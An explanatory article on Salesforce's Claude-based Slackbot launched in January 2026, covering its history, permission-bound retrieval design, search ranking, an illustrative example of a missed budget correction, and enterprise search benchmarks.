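# Slackbot on Claude: Salesforce's AI Assistant for Slack, from Its January 2026 Launch

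## Slackbot, Slack and Salesforce before January 2026

Slackbot is the assistant that comes with Slack, the workplace messaging service that Salesforce owns. On 13 January 2026 Salesforce released a rebuilt version that runs on Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, and answers employees' questions from their company's messages, files and customer records. The release drew attention because it gave an AI assistant to people who already had Slack open all day, and because Salesforce's co-founder Parker Harris called it the fastest-adopted feature in the firm's 27-year history, as Çıtak (2026) reported in *Slackbot now has agentic capabilities thanks to Anthropic*.

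### The three companies

Slack began as an internal messaging tool that Stewart Butterfield's company, Tiny Speck, wrote while making an online game called Glitch. The company gave up on the game and released the tool to the public in August 2013. A company that uses Slack has a workspace, where conversations run in channels, usually one for each project, team or topic. Any member can read a public channel, but only invited members can read a private one. Members can also send each other direct messages. Butterfield said the name stood for "Searchable Log of All Conversation and Knowledge". That is a fair description, because after a few years of use a company has a very large log that includes many decisions nobody wrote down anywhere else.

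Past conversations in Slack can be hard to find. Slack's designers call this the "can't find stuff" problem, according to Salesforce's *5 Strategies Slack Used to Design an AI Agent People Love*. People remember that a conversation took place but not whether it was in a channel, a direct message or a comment on a canvas, which is Slack's name for a shared document. One participant in Slack's research called the service "a black hole of knowledge" in which colleagues answer the same questions repeatedly.

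Salesforce sells software for customer relationship management, or CRM. A CRM system records each customer's contacts, past purchases, deals under negotiation and open complaints. Sales staff update the records, and managers use them to forecast revenue. The information is stored in fixed fields, which makes it easy to count and sort, but the reasons behind an entry, such as why a deal stalled, often come up only in conversation.

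Salesforce agreed to buy Slack in December 2020 and completed the purchase on 21 July 2021. *Salesforce completes $27.7B Slack acquisition* gives the price as $27.7 billion. The main argument for the deal at the time was remote work. Salesforce (2021) said the two companies would create a "digital HQ" linking employees, customers and partners with the programs they use every day. The announcement mentions AI once, in a quotation from an outside analyst, and the idea that Slack's archive would be valuable because a machine could read it came later.

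Anthropic develops AI models and sells access to them, and its main product is Claude. The company is a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company with a formal commitment to a public good.

### The old Slackbot

Slackbot is almost as old as Slack, and until 2026 it followed fixed rules. It delivered reminders and, according to Slack's old help page, notified people when a colleague mentioned them in a channel they had not joined or when someone archived one of their channels. It could also answer questions about Slack. In another guide, Slack explained that a user who wanted to change a display name could type a keyword or two, and that Slackbot offered links to help articles if it had no stored answer.

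Companies could add their own rules. An administrator chose a trigger phrase and a reply, and Slackbot posted the reply whenever someone used the phrase. Slack's example was the office Wi-Fi password. If a message contained several triggers, Slackbot responded only to the longest. For example, if a company had set separate replies for "wifi" and "wifi password", a message containing "wifi password" got only the second reply. Because Slackbot matched text and couldn't recognize different wordings of the same question, a newcomer who asked how to get online without using either phrase got no reply.

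In an October 2025 interview that Notebookcheck quoted, Rob Seaman, then Slack's chief product officer, called this version "fairly rudimentary". That seems right, though rules have the advantage that a fixed reply is the same every time and an administrator can check it in advance.

### One question, step by step

The launch announcement from Salesforce (2026) includes the example question "What did we decide about the Q4 budget?" Unlike the new Slackbot, the old one could have answered it only if somebody had foreseen the question, written a custom response, and kept that response up to date.

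A large language model, such as Claude, reads the question and writes the answer. It is an AI system trained on text to read and write language. Training lets the model recognise that "decide", "sign off" and "go with the lower figure" may all refer to the same event. But the company's budget discussion was not in the training text, so a model relying on training alone could only decline to answer or produce something that merely sounded plausible.

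The new Slackbot is therefore an agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps to complete a request. For the budget question, the obvious first step is a search. The model cannot open Slack's archive by itself, so it issues a tool call, a request to another program, in this case to search for messages about the Q4 budget. Slack's search program returns text, and the model then either writes an answer or searches again with different terms. Other tool calls create or change things. If the employee asks for the decision as a document to share, the model can call the tool that creates a canvas, a step Seaman described as an "internal tool call" in ITPro's *The AI-enabled Slackbot is now generally available*.

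The search results depend on permissions, the rules for which messages, files and records each employee may see or change. Seaman told reporters at the launch briefing that Slackbot searches with the credentials of the person asking, according to The AI Economy's *Meet Slackbot, Your New Worksidekick*. That covers public channels, the private channels that person belongs to, and that person's own direct messages. Two colleagues can therefore get different answers to the same question, for example when a finance director belongs to the private channel where a decision was made and a new analyst does not.

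The search results then have to fit into the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time. The window also holds the product's standing instructions, the question and the conversation so far. Its size is counted in tokens, units of text that are often only part of a word. Years of company messages will not fit, so the agent searches them first and then reads the results. Seaman (2026) wrote in *How We Rebuilt Slackbot* that Slack's engineers let the agent filter by date and sender to keep irrelevant text out of the window.

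Model use is also priced by the token, so every extra message the model reads adds to the cost of the answer. A better model does not prevent search failures. If the search misses the one message in which the finance director changed the figure, that message never enters the context window, and the model may report the earlier figure with no sign that anything is wrong. Slackbot links to its sources so that users can check its answers. Its designers admit in Salesforce's account of their work that it will sometimes get things wrong.

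### Slack AI, 2024

Salesforce moved from fixed rules to an agent in stages. In March 2023 it announced a ChatGPT app for Slack with OpenAI, and on 14 February 2024 it launched its own set of features under the name Slack AI. Users could ask a question in ordinary language and get a short answer drawn from Slack messages. They could also condense a long thread with one click, or summarise a channel's unread messages, its last seven days or any chosen period. Summaries linked to the original messages. Salesforce announced the features as a paid add-on for Enterprise plans, available only in English. Anthropic was among the companies that had tested them, well before it became the supplier behind Slackbot.

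In April 2024 Salesforce extended the add-on to all paid plans, at $10 per user per month for Pro and Business+. It also added a daily morning digest of channels that a user wanted to follow without reading in full. Salesforce said customers were saving an average of 97 minutes per user each week, but that figure came from an internal analysis and is best read as a sales claim.

These features differed from an agent in that the engineers had decided beforehand what the model would read and what kind of text it would produce. Allen and Nyberg, in *How Slack AI Processes Billions of Messages to Reduce Information Overload*, explain that running a language model on every Slack message would have cost too much. The team therefore produced the daily digests overnight in batches and limited how many requests needing an immediate reply could be processed at once. For thread summaries, they gave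 more weight to decisions, action items and messages with many reactions, and less to repetition and asides. A user could get a summary of a thread, but had to compare the thread with a spreadsheet and put the result in a document by hand.

By October 2025, Slack had added AI features, such as summaries and search answers, to its paid plans, and the more expensive plans included more of them, according to Salesforce Ben.

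### Agentforce, and why Salesforce wanted it in Slack

Salesforce bet more heavily on a different product, Agentforce, which it launched in 2024. Businesses use Agentforce to build and run AI agents on their customer data. A business can build an agent for one kind of job, such as preparing sales presentations, and let staff or customers use it.

Slack's *Introducing the Agentic OS* (2025) describes several agents that Salesforce showed working inside Slack at its Dreamforce conference in October 2025. Agentforce Sales answers questions about deals and updates customer records. The IT agent resets passwords and, for harder problems, opens a channel and brings in the right people. The HR agent takes requests for time off and passes questions to a human when necessary. Channel Expert answers recurring questions in a channel, using a company's Slack history. These agents serve a team or a function,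 whereas Slackbot works for one employee at a time, with that employee's permissions.

Salesforce gave two main reasons for wanting people to use such agents in Slack. First, an agent that can read both CRM records and Slack conversations should give better advice than one with the records alone. A record may show that a deal slipped by a quarter, for example, while the explanation is in a Slack channel. Salesforce's *Slack is your agentic OS* calls conversational data "the gold of the agentic era", and companies had so far been unable to get much out of it. Second, many employees never open the CRM system but spend the day in Slack, where they can use an agent without learning a new program.

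Both arguments are plausible, and a company that had paid $27.7 billion for Slack would be expected to make them. The AI Economy observed that Slack's recent features were meant to keep workers in the app longer as well as to speed up their work. Salesforce also invited OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others to bring their own agents into Slack, which suggests that it wanted work to happen there even when a customer preferred another company's agent.

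More agents make it harder for an employee to know which one to ask. At the January 2026 launch, Salesforce still only planned for Slackbot to solve this, with future versions that would take any request and find the right agent for it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Salesforce makes revamped Slackbot generally available* (2026). Allen, an engineer on Slack AI, had already called the hand-off a significant hurdle, because the software must work out when an Agentforce agent would serve the user better and then give that agent enough context to be useful, as Allen and Nyberg report.

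### October to December 2025

According to Seaman, the new Slackbot started as a weekend side project. Slack's staff used an unfinished version in their own work and opened a channel for feature requests, which grew to thousands of members across Salesforce. Salesforce then released Slackbot to all its employees before piloting it with a group of existing Slack AI customers.

At Dreamforce on 13 October 2025, Slack publicly presented a "completely rebuilt" Slackbot that could draw up a project plan from a canvas or meeting transcript, pick out the day's priorities, and find a file from a few half-remembered details. It connected to Google Drive, Microsoft's OneDrive, Salesforce and Slack's own messages. TechRepublic's *Slack Powers Up Slackbot to AI Assistant* noted that it was still in its pilot phase, with a sidebar where users typed their requests. General release was due early in 2026.

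A day later Salesforce and Anthropic announced a wider partnership. The two had worked together since 2024, according to The AI Economy's *Salesforce Brings Slack and Agentforce Into Claude* (2026). The new agreement had three parts, which Salesforce (2025) set out:

- Claude became a preferred model in Agentforce for regulated industries such as finance and healthcare. Customers would reach it through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosting AI models, with all of Claude's traffic kept inside Salesforce's private cloud.
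- The companies would build AI products for particular industries, starting with financial services.
- They would connect Claude and Slack more closely in both directions. Claude could read Slack channels and files through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI programs to outside data, and Slack users could call on Claude without leaving Slack.

Each company was also the other's customer. Salesforce was giving its engineers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while Anthropic used Slack for internal communication and Agentforce for sales. Anthropic's announcement gives the same terms. Neither company mentioned Slackbot when announcing the October partnership, and it would be a mistake to treat that deal as the Slackbot contract. The deal does show that Salesforce had cleared Claude for sensitive customer data three months before Slackbot's release.

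On 8 December Anthropic released a test version of Claude Code for Slack, described in its *Claude Code and Slack* (2025). A developer who sees a bug report in a channel can type @Claude. The software checks whether the request is a coding task and, if so, starts a Claude Code session with recent messages from the channel and thread as background. It selects a code repository from those the developer has connected, posts progress in the thread, and finishes with a link for reviewing the changes and proposing them for the codebase.

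This was Anthropic's own app, separate from Slackbot, and it required a Claude account. Slack was therefore about to offer two assistants built on the same family of models, one from Salesforce and one from Anthropic. In *Anthropic Previews Claude Code for Slack* (2025), published on 9 December, Salesforce welcomed Claude Code for Slack as one more agent in Slack and also mentioned that Slackbot was "now in preview".

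## The launch of January 2026

On 13 January 2026 Salesforce began rolling out the new Slackbot at no extra charge to customers on Business+ and Enterprise+, two of Slack's paid plans. Salesforce said the rollout would be phased through January and February. Amy Bauer, the product lead for Slackbot, said the mobile rollout would finish by 3 March, according to VentureBeat's *Salesforce rolls out new Slackbot AI agent* (2026).

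Users opened the assistant from an icon to the right of Slack's search bar (Slack, 2026). It worked in every language Slack supports, including Japanese, Korean, and Simplified and Traditional Chinese, whereas Slack AI had launched in English only. Salesforce kept the old name because "people know what Slackbot is", Parker Harris told VentureBeat. Slack also kept the old Slackbot's custom responses but renamed them "automated messages".

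### What administrators could control

Salesforce's announcement gave administrators on Enterprise plans "until February 10, 2026" to set who could use Slackbot or to block it entirely. According to Slack's help page, Enterprise organisations that had neither enabled nor restricted Slackbot before 9 February would receive it gradually between 10 and 23 February. The date therefore marked the start of a default rollout to those organisations, not a deadline after which every company had to accept the assistant.

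An administrator who missed it could still turn Slackbot off afterwards. Slack described the same control in March, after the rollout ended, and its help page still described it in November 2026.

Business+ administrators could turn Slackbot on or off only for everyone, while Enterprise+ administrators could include or exclude particular people and groups, for example by giving Slackbot to the sales team but not the legal department. Administrators on both plans could also stop Slackbot from creating and editing canvases, and could decide which files it used in its answers. Salesforce's promise that there was "nothing new to manage" was fair for employees but less so for the IT staff, who had these settings to manage.

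### What Slackbot could do at launch

According to The Decoder's *Salesforce releases new AI slackbot based on Anthropic's Claude*, Slackbot could search Slack, Salesforce's customer records, Google Drive, Box and Confluence, Atlassian's product where many companies keep internal documentation. Fagan (2026) noted in *Salesforce Upgrades Slackbot to a Personalized AI Agent* that it could also read Google calendars. By early February, Slack listed Outlook calendars as well. Developers could build search connectors for other systems, and users could upload files, including spreadsheets, PDFs and pictures.

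Slackbot's responses were always text. Slack said it could draft documents such as customer emails, talking points for meetings, briefs, outlines for blog posts and onboarding guides. It could also put longer pieces into a canvas and set reminders.

Slack's executives described some less obvious uses. Ryan Gavin, Slack's chief marketing officer, asked Slackbot each week where his team most needed his attention, and got a prioritised list though he had never told it who was on the team. ITPro reported that Seaman, by then also Slack's interim chief executive, used it to learn how to pronounce new colleagues' names, which it found in a presentation in his Google Drive. Salesforce employees used it to write their annual self-assessments. It suits that task well, because evidence of a year's work is scattered through old messages and the employee can easily spot mistakes. The self-assessment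 would still omit work that never came up in Slack or a connected service.

Salesforce had promised a good deal more than it released. The main gaps, pieced together from what executives told ITPro, The AI Economy and VentureBeat, were these:

| Task | On 13 January | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Find a free time and draft an agenda | Book the meeting, "a few weeks after" launch |
| Output | Text, including canvases | Images, presentations and videos, with no firm date |
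| Other programs | Search them for information | Create documents and support tickets in them, with no date |
| Other agents | No coordination | Choose the right agent for a request and direct it, "soon" |

The third and fourth rows depended partly on Slackbot becoming a client for the Model Context Protocol, which would let it use tools from other companies' programs. Harris was cautious about the fourth. "I still think we're in the single agent world," he told VentureBeat, adding that talk of a thousand agents working together was unrealistic.

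Salesforce's announcement described Slackbot less carefully than the company's executives did. It listed "schedule meetings" in the present tense among the things Slackbot could help with, and repeated the claim in a passage about managing the working day. Most readers would take the phrase to mean that Slackbot puts the meeting in everyone's calendar, though finding a free half hour arguably counts as help with scheduling. At least one reporter read it the first way. Law (2026), in *Salesforce Launches Slackbot as Personal AI Agent to Eliminate Context-Switching*, wrote that Slackbot "checks calendars and sends invites" and that it routed requests to specialised agents. It could not yet send invites or route requests.

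In a standard notice at the end of the announcement, Salesforce advised customers to base purchases on features that already existed, but the notice did not identify which of the announced features were unreleased. By April, Slack listed blocking out time and confirming meetings as available on several Enterprise plans, but did not list Business+. If that was the feature's first release, it took more than two months instead of a "few weeks".

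### The launch demonstration

At the press briefing, Bauer showed Slackbot preparing an executive review of a pilot in which a limited group of customers tried a new feature. Keenan (2026) gives the fullest account in *Slackbot Gets a Glow-Up*. As a warm-up, Bauer asked Slackbot which animal she resembled based on her Slack activity, and it chose a dolphin. The demonstration of the review then followed in five steps.

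1. Bauer asked for an analysis of the feedback in the pilot's Slack channel, which had 254 members. Slackbot ran one search after another, sorted the comments by sentiment, picked out common themes and suggested priorities for the product, with links to the individual comments.
2. She uploaded a picture of a dashboard showing how much customers were using the feature, and asked Slackbot to compare it with the feedback. It matched customers who used the feature little with negative comments and pointed out risks.
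3. She asked which large customers with deals open in the fourth quarter would be good candidates for early access. Slackbot took the deals from Salesforce's records and returned a ranked list, with reasons that referred back to the weaknesses found in the pilot.
4. She had Slackbot write the results into a canvas, which she could edit and share with colleagues.
5. She asked for 30 minutes on a Tuesday to discuss the canvas with the "key stakeholders". Slackbot worked out which canvas she meant, used information from the channel to decide who the stakeholders were, and compared their Google calendars, according to ITPro.

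Bauer would still have had to create the calendar event herself.

Keenan wrote that the job took minutes instead of the hours or days an employee would normally need. Most of the time saved comes from not having to carry findings from one step to the next. Someone using a search tool for the comments and a spreadsheet for the usage figures would have had to do that by hand. Slackbot kept the whole job in one conversation, so the third request could refer to "gaps" found in the first two.

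A vendor's demonstration on a task of its own choosing can show that a product is capable of something, but not how often the product gets it right. Mistakes would also be easier for a user to spot in some steps than in others. Bauer would notice at once if Slackbot had picked out the wrong stakeholders. A poor recommendation in the third step would be much harder to catch, because it rests on interpreting the comments and a picture and judging which customers would mind the feature's faults. The second step also needs some care, because people who post in a feedback channel are not a random sample of users. A link between low use and complaints could mean that the faults drove customers away, or that customers who had barely tried the feature disliked it for other reasons.

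### Why Salesforce chose Claude

The launch announcement does not mention Claude or Anthropic. Harris named the supplier in interviews, including one with CNBC that SiliconANGLE cited. The reason Harris gave VentureBeat for using Claude had little to do with the quality of its answers.

Slack sells to US federal agencies, so it needs approval under FedRAMP, the government's security scheme for cloud services. Slack's commercial service operates at the Moderate level, so a model that processes its messages has to meet the same rules. Harris said that when Slack began building the new Slackbot, Anthropic was "the only provider that could give us a compliant LLM".

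The compliance explanation is believable but narrow. It applies only to the time when work began, and VentureBeat described compliance as only part of the reason. It is also not evidence that Claude had beaten other models in a test of workplace questions, so a customer can learn little from it about whether Claude is the best model for the job.

Harris did not expect Anthropic to remain the only supplier. He said Slack would support other providers during 2026 and would use Google's Gemini "for some things". He praised Gemini's performance and cost, and left open using OpenAI's models too. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, had called language models commodities, goods so alike across suppliers that buyers choose mainly on price. Harris agreed, saying "I call them CPUs." A laptop maker can change the processor without customers thinking of it as a different laptop.

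The comparison fits the way Slackbot works, because the search system, the permissions and the canvas tool belong to Slack and would stay in place if Salesforce switched models. It fits less well with Harris's account of the choice, in which only one supplier qualified. Models also respond differently to the same instructions, so engineers who replace one have to test the product again. Still, the remark shows that Salesforce thought the value lay more in Slack's own systems than in the model.

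### The case against Copilot and Gemini

Salesforce was entering a market where Microsoft already had Copilot in Teams and its Office programs, and Google had Gemini in Workspace. When VentureBeat asked what set Slackbot apart, Seaman answered "proximity". A person who is already in Slack doesn't have to open another program or explain the project from the beginning.

The other half of the pitch was that employees had nothing to set up, since Slackbot could use whatever they could already read. Luis Madrigal, chief information officer of the YouTube star MrBeast's company, Beast Industries, a pilot customer, said that turning it on had needed little more than "a quick security review". Salesforce's *Meet Slackbot, Your Personal Agent for Work* attributed the advantage to location and context and "not so much the AI model". That follows from Harris's view of models as processors, because if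 every competitor can buy an equally good model, the difference has to come from something else.

Benioff made the case more crudely in a post on 3 February, calling Copilot "Clippy 2.0", after the animated paper clip that Microsoft once put in Office, CX Today reported. He also wrote that Slackbot "unleashes agents", although the announcement three weeks earlier had described work with other agents as a future feature. Microsoft had answered his earlier attacks by saying that Copilot's customer base had grown by more than 60% in one quarter and that its daily users had more than doubled. A buyer can't tell from the insult or the figures which assistant gives better answers. Finding out would require asking both the same questions, using the same company's data.

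Microsoft and Google can also use the proximity argument, which limits its force. For someone who spends the day in Excel and Teams, Copilot is the closest assistant. Gizmodo's *Your Slack Is Infected With an AI Agent Now* objected that most workplaces use Slack only to communicate and do their actual work elsewhere. This is slightly overstated, because making decisions in conversation is part of the work, and Slackbot could read files in Google Drive and Box. But the objection does weaken the claim about setup, because the more work a company does outside Slack, the more services someone has to connect before Slackbot has the full context.

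Keenan, an independent analyst who follows Salesforce, contrasted Slackbot with Copilot, which Microsoft presents as a member of the team that takes part in group chats. Slackbot stayed in its own panel and answered one person, drawing on everything that person could open, including hundreds of channels they might never read. Keenan was enthusiastic and saw immediate value for companies that already relied on Slack. But he wrote that the strategy mainly served existing Salesforce customers, and that it was unclear whether an assistant like this would persuade other companies to adopt Slack. Salesforce hoped it would, and Dataconomy reported that the company expected to win users from Microsoft Teams.

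Keenan's doubt seems right, partly because the third step of the demonstration depended on the customer records being in Salesforce. When VentureBeat asked about connecting Slackbot to competing systems such as HubSpot and Microsoft Dynamics, Salesforce's representatives gave no specifics. A company that used Slack but kept its customer records in one of those systems could not count on the same result.

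In *Salesforce's Slackbot Goes GA*, Kirkpatrick (2026) read Salesforce's pitch as being about "context governance", which here means control over which company data the AI may use and on whose behalf. Kirkpatrick works for Futurum, a research firm that also advises technology vendors, but this reading doesn't flatter Salesforce much, since it implies that the product's main attraction isn't its intelligence.

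Part of Slackbot's advantage in context came from Salesforce's power to decide who else could read Slack. Glean, which sells search and AI assistants for workplaces, released a personal assistant in September 2025 that, according to Fagan, closely resembled the new Slackbot. Four months earlier, Salesforce had changed the rules for outside access to Slack's data, which cut Glean off. Glean says the two companies later resolved the matter.

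## How Slackbot finds an answer in a company's data

Because Slackbot answers from search results, its accuracy depends on how Slack indexes and ranks messages and on how thoroughly Slackbot searches them.

### Making messages searchable

Like the index of a book, a search index lists terms and where each one occurs, so software can look up a term without reading everything. According to Salesforce's *Architect the Future UI*, every message enters a pipeline within milliseconds of delivery. The pipeline indexes the message, sends notifications and prepares the text for retrieval. An employee can therefore ask about a conversation that has just ended, and Slackbot does not have to read through months of raw messages to answer.

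Slack searches files in other services differently. Slack's *How we built enterprise search to be secure and private* explains that Slack sends each query to the other service's search system and gets back current results that the user is allowed to open. When Slack added Google Drive and GitHub to its search, it decided not to copy their contents into its own databases, so it has no copies that could go out of date. But its results depend on how well the other service searches, so if Google Drive's search misses a spreadsheet, Slackbot can't find it this way either.

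Companies can also set how long Slack keeps their messages. Slack regularly removes expired messages from its database and its search index, so at a company that deletes messages after a year, Slackbot cannot find a discussion from two years ago.

### Why Slack does not train the model on messages

Training the model on a company's messages would let it answer without searching, but nothing would stop it from revealing one employee's private information to another.

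Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces. Suppose a company trained a model on all its channels, including a private one where the HR team discusses salaries. The salary discussions would affect the same weights as everything else, so nobody could remove the HR channel's influence when someone outside HR asked a question. The company could instruct the model not to reveal salaries, but that is much weaker protection than never giving it the text. Training a separate model for each employee would avoid the problem in principle, but the company would have to retrain a model every time somebody joined or left a private channel.

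Slack says it decided against training a generative model on customers' data when it built Slack AI because it could not give strong enough guarantees against leaks between customers. It chose retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) instead, in which software fetches relevant text for each request and gives it to an unmodified model along with the question. The software fetches only what the person asking may see, and the model retains nothing afterwards. In its *Privacy principles*, Slack promises not to train generative models on customer data unless the customer opts in.

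Retrieval also has practical advantages. A new message is available almost immediately, a deleted one stops appearing in searches, and the answer can link to the messages it came from. The main disadvantage is that the answer depends on how well the search works. Slack's engineers noted that each request takes longer as they add more text, so they can't make up for a poor search by sending the model everything.

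### The loop of searches

Salesforce calls the design of the new Slackbot "tools in a loop". For a question about past messages, the loop runs roughly like this:

1. Slackbot gives the model the employee's question, its standing instructions and a list of the tools it can call.
2. The model responds with one or more tool calls. A search call contains words to look for and, where useful, filters such as a sender or a range of dates.
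3. Slack's software runs the calls, at the same time where possible, and returns the results that the employee has permission to see.
4. The model reads the results. If they are sufficient, it writes an answer with links. Otherwise it goes back to step 2 and tries different words, people or dates.

If a call would change something in an outside system, Slackbot normally asks for approval first.

Filters help because people rarely phrase questions in the form a search engine needs. In Slack's example, "slides Sarah made for the marketing meeting last week", "Sarah" becomes an author filter and "last week" becomes a date range, so only the remaining words need to match the text. Slack's ordinary search bar does this conversion, and Slackbot can use the same filters.

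Seaman calls running several searches at once, and repeating them, the team's "biggest technical unlock". Early versions mostly ran a basic natural-language search. The new Slackbot can run several related queries at once, including synonyms, and use the results to search further. Jaime DeLanghe, who became Slack's chief product officer after Seaman, gave an example on the podcast Chain of Thought in September 2026. When DeLanghe asks for news of a project, Slackbot finds a keyword, starts about five searches with related keywords, narrows the results and summarizes what remains.

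DeLanghe also said that Slack's own software does much of this work before any text reaches the model. A single search call from the model may therefore trigger several searches that the call did not specify. An employee would hardly notice these extra searches, but they make Slackbot harder to compare with other assistants. As of September, outside companies' agents could use Slack's search but not this more thorough version.

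Search results may also show too little of a conversation. A message that reads "fine, let's go with the lower one" can't be understood without the thread above it. *AgenticRAG* (2026) describes an agent for company documents that has separate tools to search the collection, find a phrase inside a file, and open the file's text when the excerpts are not enough. Slackbot similarly needs to read the messages around a search result, particularly for decisions, because people often agree to something without repeating what it was.

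Employees can see the steps Slackbot is taking and stop it if it goes in the wrong direction. For harder questions, Slack offers a "deep research" setting that searches all available sources, including the web, and can take up to ten minutes.

### What the ranking favours

A search for "budget" in a large company may match thousands of messages, so the order of the results matters. Slack's own models rank the results before the language model writes a response. According to Seaman, the ranking takes into account the user's ties to other people and channels, which Slack calls affinity.

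The most detailed explanation of affinity is from 2017, long before Slackbot used a language model. Slack defined a user's affinity for another user as how likely they were to read that user's messages. Its search engine first collected messages using a few signals that were quick to calculate, and a second program then reordered them using more signals. The strongest signals included the message's age, how well its words matched the query, the searcher's affinity for the author, how important the channel was to the searcher, and whether anyone had pinned the message or reacted to it with an emoji.

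The engineers trained that program on users' clicks. If someone skipped one result and clicked the next, the program learned to prefer messages like the one clicked. But people tend to click results near the top. A result was on average 30% more likely to get a click than the one below it, so early versions mostly learned to reproduce the existing order. The engineers corrected for this by giving extra weight to clicks further down the list. With the new ranking, 9% more searches led to a click, and clicks on the top result rose by 27%. Slack has probably changed the system a lot since then, and it has not published the current weights.

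Affinity is a sensible signal for most questions. Someone who searches for "roadmap" usually wants their own team's roadmap, and the people whose messages they read are a good clue to which team that is. Affinity works less well when the answer came from someone the employee rarely reads, such as a lawyer or finance director, who can often overrule a team's decision.

Recency and popularity have a similar weakness. DeLanghe said on Chain of Thought that Slack is "not always the best at knowing what's correct" but is good at identifying what is most recent and fairly good at identifying what people have engaged with. DeLanghe argued that combining the two mostly gives the currently accurate answer. That is plausible for a fast-moving project, but it fails when a popular announcement is later corrected in a message that hardly anyone notices.

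### A decision that was later reversed

The following invented messages show how this can happen. Lena works in marketing and can read all three channels. On 25 September she asks Slackbot, "What did we decide about the Q4 marketing budget?"

| Date | Channel | Sender | Message | Reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | #q4-planning | Ruth, head of marketing | Decided: the Q4 marketing budget is $400,000. | 14 |
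| 17 September | #finance-updates | Helen, finance director | After the board call, marketing gets $320,000 for October to December. This replaces the figure from the 3rd. | 0 |
| 22 September | #marketing | Owen, events manager | Reminder: our Q4 budget is $400,000, so send me your requests. | 6 |

Suppose the model starts with a single search for messages containing "Q4" and "budget". It finds Ruth's announcement and Owen's reminder but misses Helen's correction, which contains neither term. The two messages agree, and they come from different people almost three weeks apart. The model answers $400,000 and links to both. The answer is wrong, although both links work and both messages contain that figure.

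Better ranking alone would not help, because Helen's message was never among the results. Even if it had been, the signals described above would have ranked Ruth's and Owen's messages higher, because Lena reads both of them every day, their messages have more reactions, and Owen's is the newest.

A second search corrects the mistake. The model now has the date of the decision, 3 September, so it can look for later messages that mention marketing along with words such as "replaces", "revised" or "instead". It could also look for anything the finance director has sent about marketing since then. Either search finds Helen's message. The model can then answer that the budget is $320,000, that Helen reduced it on 17 September, and that Owen's reminder still gives the old figure.

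Owen's reminder came after the correction, so always trusting the newest message would not have been enough. In *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), a test that uses simulated company records, the right answer to a question about how things stand now comes from the latest correction that applies, even if somebody mentions an older value afterwards.

A search engine that compares meanings might have matched "October to December" with "Q4" the first time. This method, called vector search, converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. But in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a test of questions about a company's internal documents, vector search scored only 32.8% for correctness on the category of questions designed to suit it.

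Knowing when to search again is harder. Seaman wrote that Slackbot digs deeper if it does not find the answer immediately. In Lena's case it appears to have found the answer, so it would have to look for a correction to an answer that already seemed settled. Running several searches at once makes it more likely that Slackbot finds the correction by luck, because one of them might use "October" instead of "Q4". Slack has not published a rule for when Slackbot stops searching, if one exists.

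### What the links can and cannot catch

DeLanghe told Chain of Thought that Slackbot almost always cites something from Slack, and recalled seeing it answer without a source perhaps once or twice. The links make many errors easy to catch. But Lena could check both of her links and still have the wrong budget, because neither message refers to Helen's correction.

Slack's automatic checks have the same limit. They detect invented people and channels, and links to files and messages that don't exist. Slack replaces these with labels such as "Link not found". The checks Slack describes don't cover a working link to a decision that someone has since reversed.

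Slack advises users to name the channels or people to search, and warns against simply telling Slackbot to try again after it says it doesn't know. Without new instructions, it is likely to make up an answer. Naming the right channel helps, but finding that channel is much of the work Slackbot is meant to do.

The same help page also gives advice that is harder to defend. It tells users that unfamiliar information is likely to be a hallucination, meaning something the model made up, because Slackbot uses only information they have access to. But people have access to far more than they have read. For example, Lena needs the information in Helen's message, which would be unfamiliar to her.

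A written answer is the wrong tool for some jobs. In Tessl's *How Slack AI Agents Accelerate Dev Productivity* (2025), Samuel Messing, who leads engineering for search and AI at Slack, gave the example of a news company with a channel full of Associated Press updates. A summary is useful to someone who wants to know what is happening in Bulgaria, but staff who have to deal with every update need the complete list in chronological order, which ordinary search gives them.

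### How well AI agents do on this kind of task

Seven months before Slackbot's release, Salesforce's research group published a test that showed how difficult workplace search was. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced HERB, a benchmark that simulates a software company with 530 employees and 30 products. Its 39,190 items include 33,632 Slack messages, along with documents, meeting transcripts and records of code changes.

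The researchers wrote 41 question templates by hand and then used language models to generate the conversations and documents that would contain the answers. They also added distractions, such as teams that seem to be working on a product but later drop out. One template asks which features a team discussed but never built. To answer it, an agent has to collect proposals from chats and meetings and compare them with the code the team wrote. HERB has 815 questions with answers in the data and 699 without.

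The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 32.96 out of 100. The score is an average of quality ratings and measures of how many correct items an answer lists, so it does not mean the agent answered a third of the questions correctly. The best system without an agent loop, also using GPT-4o, scored 20.61.

The most useful result for understanding Slackbot comes from giving one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same questions with different material to read:

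| What Gemini 2.5 Flash had to work with | Score |
|---|---|
| An agent's search of the whole company | 25.41 |
| An agent's search of data on the right product only | 41.86 |
| All the data on the right product, with no search | 76.55 |
| Only the items needed for the answer | 85.76 |

The model did well when it was given the right text but badly when it had to find it, so Choubey and colleagues concluded that retrieval was the main bottleneck. They read 50 of the GPT-4o agent's attempts and found that it tended to rely on the first result instead of searching further, which is the mistake in Lena's example. Search was not the only problem, though, because the last row of the table shows that Gemini still lost about 14 points when given exactly the right evidence.

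The agents were also poor at recognising when a question had no answer. The GPT-4o agent recognised only 23% of the unanswerable questions, and results for the other models ranged from 6% to 64%.

These scores are old, and none came from Claude. Researchers still use HERB, but not always in the same form. *Follow the Entities* (2026), for instance, reduced the collection to 6,365 documents, so scores on that version can't be compared with those from 2025.

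*SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that is closer to Slackbot's work. The researchers built a real Slack workspace in which people and AI agents carried out research projects together. It has 15 channels and about 3,000 messages, with links to code and Google Docs. People wrote about 35% of the messages and substantially rewrote another 35%. The 140 tasks include finding facts, summarising, recognising questions that have no answer, and inferring things from people's behaviour, such as who is not doing their share.

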